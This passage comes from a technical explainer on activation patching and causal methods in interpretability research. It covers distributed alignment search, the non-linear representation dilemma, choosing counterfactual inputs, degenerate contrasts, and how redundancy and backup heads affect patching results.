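Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this freedom to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They measured the total effect as a proportional change:

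13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they ran the sentence about the nurse but set the neuron to its value from the sentence about the man. To measure the direct effect, they ran the sentence about the man but held the neuron at its value from the sentence about the nurse. They applied the same method to attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them.

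These effects are measured exactly, but it is less clear which concept they should be attributed to. "Man" differs from "nurse" in gender, but it also names no occupation. A neuron that responds to occupations might therefore change its value too, and its effect on the pronoun would be measured just as exactly. The result is well defined as the effect of giving a neuron a certain value, but calling it the effect of gender information requires further argument.

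### Many vectors for one concept

The instruction "set this vector to v" describes one intervention. Compare it with the instruction "remove the information that the subject is plural", for a model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" and should continue with "are". The epidemiologists' argument about versions of treatment applies to this second instruction:

1. A concept such as "plural" groups many activation vectors under one value.
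2. Vectors with the same value can produce different outputs when a researcher inserts them into the same run.
3. The name of the concept does not determine which of these vectors to insert.
4. The run therefore has no single output "without the plural", only one output for each vector.
5. So "the effect of the plural" names no single quantity until someone specifies how to choose the vector.

A small invented network shows how this can happen. The site holds two numbers, a and b. A researcher has trained a *probe*, a classifier that predicts a concept from activations, and the probe's score is a + b. A positive score means plural, a negative score means singular, and zero indicates neither. The later layers compute the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as 2a + b.

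| Vector at the site (a, b) | Probe score | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe no longer detects the plural after any of the three replacements. One makes "is" and "are" about equally likely in the model's output, one leaves "are" more likely, and one makes "is" more likely.

A concept clearly groups many vectors together. Sentences about keys, dogs and senators all have plural subjects, but their activations differ because they also carry other information. The argument also requires those vectors to have different effects, which is an empirical claim and may not hold. If the later layers computed 1.5 × (a + b), for example, all three replacements would give a logit difference of 0, so the effect of removing the plural would be a single number.

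The name of a concept doesn't determine the vector, even if do(x) means, as Pearl might argue, the smallest change that makes the variable equal to x. The researcher still has to choose how to measure the size of a change. By straight-line distance, the nearest vector with a probe score of zero is (0, 0). If the smallest change is the one that alters the fewest coordinates, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are tied and (0, 0) is ruled out. Pearl's consistency theorem doesn't determine the vector either, because it applies to variables in the causal model, and this network's equations contain a and b but not "plural". The researcher has to define the concept as a function of the activation before the theorem can apply to it.

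### Total cholesterol

Philosophers of science described the same structure before anyone patched a language model. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, consider a variable that is defined in terms of others. Their invented example is total cholesterol, made up of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. The two kinds vary independently, with HDL high in 20% of people and LDL high in 40%. From their probabilities we can work out the size of each group:

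| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk of heart disease becomes 10% if the treatment raises HDL and lowers LDL, and 80% if it does the reverse. The average risk in the population is about 48%, so the same intervention could help a great deal or do serious harm. An observational study would find heart disease in about 61% of people with medium cholesterol, which is wrong for both treatments.

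Spirtes and Scheines list several possible answers to the question "What is the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium?" A researcher could report the whole range of possible effects, assign probabilities to the different ways of setting cholesterol to medium, or reply "can't tell". Reporting one possible value as if it were the only one would be misleading. They point out that a randomised trial would give this misleading answer, and researchers couldn't tell from the trial that the result depended on how the doctors changed the cholesterol.

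A patching experiment with one donor sentence has the same weakness. Its result could depend on features of the donor unrelated to the concept, and a reader could not tell this from a single number.

In a variation on the example, the risk of heart disease is 30% for everyone with medium total cholesterol, whichever kind is high. The effect on heart disease is then *determinate*, meaning that every way of setting total cholesterol to medium gives the same risk. But the effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still indeterminate, because the risk can be 20% or 90% depending on the HDL level. Similarly, a concept can have a determinate effect on the choice between "is" and "are" but an indeterminate effect on the rest of the sentence.

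Data can also show whether an effect is determinate. If total cholesterol has a determinate effect on heart disease, then among people with the same total cholesterol, indicators of HDL and LDL don't help to predict heart disease. Researchers can run a similar test on a network, and they have an advantage over the doctors, who may not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. They can take hundreds of donor sentences with singular subjects, patch the activation from each into the same run, and check whether the output varies with the subject's meaning, the length of the sentence or anything else. If it does, they should report the range. Spirtes and Scheines note that determinacy requires special values of the probabilities, and so would normally be a coincidence. It could be less of a coincidence in a network if training has made the later layers respond to the subject's number and ignore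 whatever else is at the site.

### Definitions that other people can check

Hernán's argument has a more radical version in interpretability. Causal graphs, potential outcomes and mediation formulas all take their variables as given, so they can't be used to check whether those variables were defined well. For example, if a researcher claims that an attention head causes a model to be truthful, even an exact intervention on the head doesn't determine what "truthful" means. On this view, the choice of variables is always partly subjective, and intervening on neurons or subspaces instead of heads makes the intervention finer without making the concept label more accurate.

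The remedy on this view is to make the subjective part reproducible. Researchers define the concept in ordinary language and have a language model apply the definition to many texts. People then check a sample of the labels, and the researchers publish the definition and the checking procedure with their code. The exact definition matters because "helpfulness" is a different variable from "helpfulness that does not increase the provider's legal liability". A reader who disagrees with a definition can inspect a hundred cases and propose a better one.

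Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without human labels, still depends on choices about which data to use, how to represent them, and what counts as similar or independent, so it does not discover the variables entirely by itself. These choices are harder to notice because they are made at an earlier stage. Those who hold this view accept that every science has to choose its variables, and they ask only that researchers state their choices openly, so their argument does not condemn science in general.

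Published definitions can ensure that two laboratories mean the same thing by "a sentence with a plural subject". But the laboratories could agree on the label of every sentence and still get different results because they insert different vectors for the same label. Researchers therefore also have to specify which part of the activation carries the concept. "Subjective" is too strong a word for what follows the choice of definition, because an experiment can test whether vectors with the same label have the same effect.

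### Learning which part of the activation carries a concept

*Distributed alignment search* is a method for finding that part. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm and its intermediate variables, then looks for a part of the network that behaves like each variable. Earlier work had looked for a separate group of neurons for each variable, but a network can spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables.

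Their smallest example is a network with two hidden neurons that outputs "true" only when both its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. The neurons compute:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer in all four cases. To test whether h₁ represents the first input, we can run the network on (0, 1) and patch in the value of h₁ from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60. If h₁ represented the first input, the network would behave as if both inputs were 1 and output "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs "false".

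The weights have rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂. We can repeat the patch in these coordinates. The recipient run has (0, 1), the donor supplies a 1 for the first coordinate, and the result is (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The network was already implementing the algorithm, but in coordinates that don't line up with individual neurons.

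In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it:

1. Choose a recipient input and a donor input, and work out what the algorithm would output if one of its variables took its value from the donor.
2. Rotate both activations, copy a chosen set of coordinates from the donor's into the recipient's, and rotate the result back.
3. Let the network finish the run, and compare its output with the algorithm's.
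4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's own weights alone.
5. Test the finished rotation on new pairs of inputs.

The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patches after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. The original version needs a manual search for the number of coordinates to copy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn that number as well.

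The method partly solves the problem of versions. Once the rotation is fixed, "give this variable its value from that donor" describes a single operation. Different donors may still supply different vectors for the same value, but high accuracy shows that these differences rarely change the network's answer. They could change its confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure.

A variable can also get a perfect score when its label is misleading. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found perfect matches in two experiments. In the first, they trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that two matching pairs, or two mismatched pairs, count as "the same". The network had computed and stored whether each pair matched, and they could not break this information down into the identities of the objects. In the second, they used a language model that judges whether one sentence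 follows from another when the two differ by a single word. The subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words ("dog" entails "mammal") actually held the identities of the two words, so the model had not computed the relation at that site.

Geiger and his co-authors chose rotations, but a more flexible translation would find more matches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with two circuits for the same task. The first compares each pair and then compares the two results. The second has a part that records whether the first pair matches, but it computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and no part records whether the second pair matches. Whether the second pair matches can still be worked out from the first pair's result and the final answer, so a suitable translation turns the second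 circuit into the first. But to set the first pair's result in the translated circuit, a researcher must also rewrite how the original circuit computes its final answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether we would want to say that the second circuit carries out the first one's algorithm, and they conclude that such claims are always relative to a class of permitted translations.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention without anyone knowing where the network represents each variable. An *alignment* specifies these locations by assigning separate parts of the activation to separate variables.

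### Matching any network to any algorithm

What happens if any reversible translation is allowed? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test then loses its meaning. Their theorem takes any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
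- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some translation makes the network match the algorithm perfectly for every intervention that uses values from actual inputs. Sutter and colleagues argue that the conditions are mild. For example, they prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, if we ignore numerical rounding.

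The proof turns the translation into something like a lookup table. No two inputs share an activation, and there are far more real numbers than inputs, so the translation can make each coordinate identify the entire input. A patch then combines a coordinate from the donor with coordinates from the recipient. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the translation can map it to an unused activation that produces the answer required by the algorithm, and there are always enough of these. The network contributes little beyond a supply of activations for each answer. An epidemiologist would be in a similar position if she could see how each way of reaching a BMI of 25 turned out for a patient and then choose which one to count.

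Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice by comparing rotations with flexible translations built from reversible neural networks. On the task of comparing two pairs, rotations matched a trained network well in its early layers and much worse in the third, which seems to show where the variables are. With flexible translations, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex translations reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

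They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order in which the names appear. Flexible translations reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. They also succeeded on trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer translation matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

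### Restricting the translation

Sutter and colleagues don't conclude that every search for an algorithm is uninformative. If researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, the theorem no longer applies, and a model can fail to match an algorithm. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear translation came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. Because this score rises as the model learns, it is more informative than a score of 100% on random weights.

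But restricting the search to linear translations assumes that networks encode causal variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, though they cite small recurrent networks that do something similar. Those networks store a sequence of symbols using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position. A researcher who allowed only rotations could miss such a variable and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't have it, but an unrestricted search will find structure anywhere. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They advise using linear translations when there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a translation's accuracy against its complexity, though they admit they have no principled way to do so. Even linear translations sometimes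 scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the translation had learned part of the task itself.

Testing the translation on new data is another check. The theorem proves that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. A lookup table would fail in the same way, but a translation that had captured how the model represents name order should have worked on the new names. A test on unfamiliar names and a comparison with a randomly initialised copy of the network would each have shown that the perfect scores were misleading, and neither requires deciding beforehand whether the encoding is linear.

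## Choosing the counterfactual input, and comparisons that cannot inform

A patch can change the output only if the donor activation differs from the one it replaces. The experiment therefore cannot detect a component that has the same activation on both inputs, no matter how much the model relies on it. The researcher's choice of counterfactual input determines what the experiment tests.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same words in Italian locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark. In their other example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that respond to only one of the politicians, but not a component that encodes that the answer should be a country, because that component's output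 is the same in both runs.

### One sentence and three counterfactuals

Take the clean input "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

| Change | Counterfactual input | What patching could detect | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the names throughout | When Mary and John went to the office, Mary gave a book to | Components that carry a particular name | The grammar, the recipient's place in the sentence, and the fact that the first name occurs twice |
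| Change the repeated name | When John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to | Components that notice the repetition or use it to rule out a name | The grammar and the whole opening clause |
| Replace the whole sentence | The bakery on the corner sells bread and cakes, and it opens at | Any component that affects the choice between the names | Almost nothing |

Replacing the whole sentence captures the widest range of effects, but the results are the hardest to interpret. A component might have an effect because it carries the name "Mary", or only because it indicates that a person should come next. The new sentence also has no word that corresponds to "Mary", so it is unclear which of its activations to patch into the position of "Mary".

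Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, needed something in between when they mapped GPT-2 small's circuit for this task. They kept each sentence's template but filled it with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar and removes the repetition. They also considered averaging activations over ordinary sentences from the task, but each of those sentences repeats a name, so the average would still have contained information about the repetition.

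Their results also show that changing the wrong feature of the input can make an important component look unimportant. Some heads in the circuit detect the repeated name and pass on where it first occurred. Four later heads, the *S-inhibition heads*, use this information to steer the name movers away from that name. When Wang and colleagues patched the detecting heads from sentences with different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When the donor sentences changed the positions instead, it was at least 88%.

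### Identical activations

A *degenerate contrast* is a comparison whose result is fixed or undefined by construction, regardless of the mechanism the network uses. The simplest case is patching a site that has the same activation in both runs.

This happens easily in language models like GPT-2, because information never moves from later positions to earlier ones. The counterfactual input in the first worked example changed only the giver: "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to". The first eight words are the same as in the clean input, so the activations at those words are the same too. Denoising at the fourth word, "Mary", therefore replaces a vector with an exact copy. If the logit difference was −3 before the patch, it is still −3, and the recovery is 0/6 = 0.

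The rule in *PatchLens* implies that the relevant information is elsewhere, but the clean sentence mentions Mary only at the fourth word.

Before patching, the researcher can subtract one activation from the other to check that they differ. If the difference is zero, the researcher should record "no contrast" instead of "no effect". A clear difference makes a null result more informative, though backup components may still hide an effect.

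A comparison whose effect is guaranteed to be zero can also be used to test the patching procedure. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) patched prompts with their own activations, so any sizeable change would have pointed to a fault in the procedure.

### Nearly identical outputs

Recovery becomes misleading when the gap between the two ordinary runs is small. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean input and 2.9 on the counterfactual input. A patch that moves the logit difference from 2.9 to 3.0 has a recovery of 0.1/0.1, or 100%, although it raises the odds of "Mary" over "John" by only about 10%. A patch that lowers it by 0.3 has a recovery of −300%. If the gap is exactly zero, recovery is undefined.

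A single pair with a very small gap can distort the average recovery. If a patch closes 3 points of a 6-point gap in one pair and moves the output by 0.5 points in another pair whose gap is 0.1, the recoveries are 50% and 500%, with a mean of 275%. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 3.5/6.1, or about 57%, which describes the patch much better.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring the gap for every pair before patching and excluding pairs below a threshold set in advance. They can also write prompts that make the outputs differ. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes patching between "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of". Both prompts listed the same possible answers, including France and Italy, and told the model to respond with one of them. Without that instruction, the model might have continued both sentences with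 the same word.

Reporting the raw change in the output also helps, because it can be informative even when recovery is meaningless. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues swapped the first two names, as in "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is still "Mary", so the gap that recovery divides by should be almost zero. Yet patching the S-inhibition heads from such sentences into the original ones moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average.

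The choice of outcome measure can make real differences look tiny. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how a model works out a fact that its prompt never states, such as the language of a passage. One measure was the right concept's percentile rank among the 248,320 tokens in the model's vocabulary, which puts first and 25th place only 0.0001 apart. On a logarithmic scale of rank, patching one middle layer had about 25 to 38 times the effect of patching any component in the earlier layers tested. On the percentile scale, the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.7, and the data were consistent with equal effects.

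### Patches that copy everything

Patching the last position after the final layer guarantees full recovery, because the patch replaces everything the rest of the computation depends on. Copying the residual stream at every position has the same result at any layer, since the model repeats the donor run from there on. With a clean value of 3 and a counterfactual value of −3, the patched value is 3 and the recovery is 6/6 = 1. A sweep of such patches would show perfect recovery at every layer, so it could not help locate where the model computes the behavior.

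A researcher can spot an uninformative comparison in advance by looking for routes from the recipient's input to the output that bypass the patched activations. If there are none, the patched run will always produce the donor's output. To confirm this experimentally, the researcher can patch in activations from several unrelated sentences and check whether the output always matches the donor's exactly.

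A patch at a late layer can come close to this without being strictly degenerate, because the activation may already contain the donor's finished answer. Mazaheri avoided this problem by choosing inputs for which an intermediate fact and a finished answer would produce different outputs. Each prompt had a passage and a table that assigned a symbol to each language. The symbols here are invented:

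- The recipient's passage is in Spanish, and its table gives 7 for Spanish and 2 for French.
- The donor's passage is in French, and its table gives 9 for French.

If the patch carries the information "French", the model looks it up in the recipient's table and answers 2, a symbol that is not in the donor's prompt. If the patch carries the donor's finished answer, it should push the model towards 9. In the 64-layer model that Mazaheri studied most closely, patches up to layer 33 had no detectable effect of the predicted kind, and the effect appeared at layer 36.

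This design also needs a safeguard against patches that merely disrupt the computation. Such a patch leaves the model guessing among four possible answers, so the model gives the predicted one a quarter of the time. The unpatched model almost never gives that answer, so comparing the patched and unpatched models makes the damage look like a 25-point effect. Mazaheri made this mistake in one run and got six false positives. The remedy was to compare the predicted answer's frequency with the average frequency of the other wrong answers.

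### Several differences at once

Changing the giver from John to Mary again leaves name and position entangled, because it changes both which name is repeated and where that name first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching the S-inhibition heads from sentences with different combinations of changes. The figures are average logit differences after the patch:

| Repeated name in the donor sentence | Same position as in the original | Other position |
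|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 (no change) | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing both the position and the name lowers the logit difference by 6.71. This contrast is ambiguous but not strictly degenerate, because the effect could have been zero. A large effect shows that the heads carry at least one of the two kinds of information, but it doesn't show which. Changing only the position lowers the logit difference by 4.54, and changing only the name lowers it by 1.78. These two effects add up to 6.32, close to the combined effect, so the heads carry both kinds of information and position matters more.

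Inputs can differ by accident. Mazaheri was trying to measure the presence of the word "Spanish" inside the model, but a table in the prompt contained that word. Mazaheri therefore put the same table in every version of the prompt. Deliberately leaving it out of some versions inflated the main result, a comparison of the model's internal states across prompts, by 26%.

When researchers can't vary one feature at a time, they can use a *control donor*, which shares some features with the real donor but lacks the one under study. Quirke patched an attention head in a Qwen model from a prompt that asked it to add times into one that asked it to subtract them. This raised the log probability of the donor's answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable. Patching from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338, or about 3.8 times. Quirke concluded that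 the patch had moved general information about the prompt and not the operation. The head had looked important in other tests, because restoring its activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

Which control donor to use depends on which explanation the researcher wants to rule out. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a donor prompt with the same rule and the same number of examples but different tokens. Any effect that remains after this change must come from information that doesn't depend on the specific tokens. The paper also describes patching randomly chosen heads outside the circuit to check that the effect was specific to the circuit's heads.

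Control donors don't rule out every alternative explanation. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), on how a prompt can override a word's usual meaning, reports recovery near or above 1 when the donor matched the item under test and negative average recovery when the donor came from another item. The effect therefore depended on what the donor contained. But a patch that only copied a finished answer would also pass this test, because a donor from another item would supply a different answer.

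### Swapping the symbol or the content

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must find the right option and name its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studies how two models do this, using questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" with the options "(A) white (B) grey (C) black (D) brown". It uses two kinds of counterfactual input. Swapping the symbols gives "(B) white (A) grey", so white stays first in the list but has a new letter. Swapping the content gives "(A) grey (B) white", so white moves to second place. Both swaps change the right answer from A to B.

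They then patched the activations at the line break after each option, from the clean run into the counterfactual run. This required another choice. The activation after "(A) white" could go to the option that also contains "white" or to the option that also has the letter A. Wong and colleagues tried both and measured recovery using the logit of the clean answer:

| Model | Options matched by | Symbols swapped | Content swapped |
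|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Content | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Symbol | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Content | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | Symbol | 0.72 | 0.91 |

When the symbols were swapped, the way of matching options made little difference in either model. When the content was swapped, matching by content worked much better in Llama, and matching by symbol worked better in Qwen. A study using only the symbol swap would have missed this difference between the models.

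Wong and colleagues also patched a single direction that a probe had learned to associate with correct options. Across both swaps and both models, matching by symbol gave recoveries between 0.38 and 0.87, while matching by content gave values close to zero in three cases and −0.28 in the fourth. Wong and colleagues took this as evidence of a component tied to the symbol.

The near-zero values may have a simpler explanation. "White" is the correct option in both runs, so its score along the "correct option" direction should be high in both. Patching that score from "white" in one run to "white" in the other would then change almost nothing, whether or not the model uses it. Comparing the two scores before the patch would show whether this happened.

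Their broader conclusion that the models first pick an option and attach its letter later rests partly on another use of swapped symbols. In ordinary prompts, A is always the first option and B the second, so probing can't distinguish activations that encode the letter from those that encode the place in the list. After they shuffled the letters, probes at the end of the option list still identified the winning option's place but not its letter. Probes near the point where the model answers identified the letter but not the place.

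### Fixed counterfactuals in MIB

Two research groups that choose different counterfactual inputs may get different results even when their methods are equally good. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark for interpretability methods, which assigns a fixed set of counterfactual inputs to every example. They argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For instance, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the recipient over a random name, rather than how it produces the recipient's name. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same fixed pairs.

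MIB covers arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, and the task of naming the recipient. Each sentence in the recipient task has eight counterfactuals, which change the names, their order, the giver or some combination of these. Mueller and colleagues test whole circuits with the counterfactual that replaces the repeated name with a third name. They test specific variables with changes of order and giver.

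For some of the pairs, competing explanations predict different answers. One original question includes the fact that salmon meat is pink and offers "A. gray B. black C. white D. pink", so the answer is D. Its counterfactual offers "E. gray Z. black F. pink L. white", so the answer is F. When we patch a site from the counterfactual into the original, the model should answer C if the site carries the position of the right option, "third", and F if it carries the letter itself.

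Mueller and colleagues also measured how well each model answers the counterfactuals. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters answered all the original colour questions correctly but only 52% of those with random letters. When a model fails on the donor input, the activation may not contain the information the patch is meant to transfer. For tests of specific variables, they therefore dropped every example in which the model got the original or any of its counterfactuals wrong.

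Fixing the counterfactuals makes scores comparable, but those counterfactuals may not suit every question. A method that scores well on MIB has found components that matter for the contrasts MIB uses.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

Templates work for names and numbers, but it is hard to write one that makes a film review negative and changes nothing else. Researchers can ask a language model to rewrite the text, but the model may also correct the spelling or change the tone. Any measured effect then includes the effect of those extra edits.

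Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score a language model's responses and help to train it. They tested their method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it did or didn't start with one. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked.

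One review that started with a vowel and had typos scored −7.6. The rewritten version, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. Comparing them suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite that version to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten texts gives an effect of 0, because neither has typos. Across the dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite became more biased as they added more typos, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

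They prove that the method works on average if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score separately from the attribute under study. The first assumption fails if, for example, a model adds polite phrases whenever it makes a text more helpful and removes them whenever it makes a text less helpful. The second rewrite would then restore the politeness along with the helpfulness, and the measured effect of helpfulness would include the effect of politeness.

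The same idea could help with activation patching, if both the donor and the recipient came from rewritten texts. But rewriting often changes the number of words, so the two texts may no longer line up token by token. There is also no objective test of whether a rewrite has changed only what it should. Reber and colleagues relied on reading the rewrites, and describe the final judgement as subjective.

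## What redundancy does to positive and null results

A patch can have no effect even when the two activations differ and the model uses the component. If another component does the same job, patching either one alone may leave the output unchanged, which would suggest that neither matters.

### Two components, patched one at a time

Suppose two parallel components, A and B, determine the output. Each has the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input. In one network, the output is 1 only if both components are 1 (an AND), and in another it is 1 if at least one is (an OR).

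| Run | A | B | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the AND network, noising either component changes the output from 1 to 0, but denoising either one leaves it at 0. In the OR network, noising either component has no effect, but denoising either one raises the output from 0 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that one noising sweep finds both inputs to an AND, and one denoising sweep finds both inputs to an OR.

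Noising A and denoising B put the network in the same state, so they give the same output. They support different conclusions because the researcher compares noising with the clean run and denoising with the counterfactual run. The interaction term from the first worked example is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It is 1 for the AND and −1 for the OR. If the output were the average of A and B, the term would be 0 and the direction of patching wouldn't matter. The head in the John and Mary example had an interaction of −3, so it behaved more like one input to an OR.

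Each input to the AND is necessary for the output but not sufficient, and each input to the OR is sufficient but not necessary. These results hold only for the chosen contrast. If the counterfactual input instead sets A to 0 but leaves B at 1, denoising A restores the AND network's output, so A looks sufficient. The OR network outputs 1 on both inputs, so there is nothing to restore.

### Causes that make no difference

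The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers take this idea for granted and that their work inherits its known problems.

One problem is *overdetermination*, where an effect has several causes, each enough by itself. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by Lewis's test the shattering depends on neither throw. Noising the OR network gives the same odd result.

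Redundancy can hide a component's role even in networks, where effects are a matter of degree. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the input of a later component whose output levels off along a logistic curve. The output is 0.50 with neither neuron, 0.95 with one and almost 1 with both. From there, removing one neuron lowers the output by less than 0.05, while removing both lowers it by about 0.50. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect above 0.1 would discard both neurons. Mueller likewise points out that thresholds turn graded effects back into a yes or no.

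In *pre-emption*, one cause acts first and stops another from acting. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her throw causes the shattering, even though Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

Mueller classifies backup components in language models as pre-emption, while Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of them as OR gates. The difference affects what patching can find. Suppose a backup stays at 0 while the main component works and switches to 1 only if the main component is removed from a clean run. Noising the main component has no effect, because the backup takes over. Noising the backup also has no effect, because it replaces 0 with 0. Denoising the main component restores the output, but denoising the backup does not, because its clean activation is also 0. Using both noising and denoising therefore finds the main component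 but misses the backup. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the main component, but this is true only if the backup compensates incompletely.

Causal dependence is also not always transitive. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. In a network with this structure, patching the middle component would change the output, but patching the first would not.

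Joseph Halpern gave conditions that guarantee dependence along a chain. In one sufficient set, every path from the first variable to the last passes through the middle one, and the first variable can produce every value of the middle one. Mueller expects individual neurons and attention heads to meet such conditions rarely, because many paths bypass them. The whole residual stream can act as a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret.

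Requiring every component of a circuit to affect the output can remove the steps that explain how a later component got its value. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier circuit for predicting "4" after 1, 2 and 3 included an internal feature that responds to successive items, but nothing in the circuit explained how that feature arose. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sample of text more than the behaviour.

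Mueller recommends reading each connection in a circuit as a local claim, using varied data, and keeping some components that affect only other components. To find redundant causes, researchers should inject high activations into inactive components as well as remove active ones. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component is still detectable.

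### Backup heads and self-repair

There was already good evidence of compensation. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once to check whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads with a strong *direct effect*, meaning the part of a head's influence on the logits that does not pass through other heads. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four closely resembled the name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two mainly copied the giver's name.

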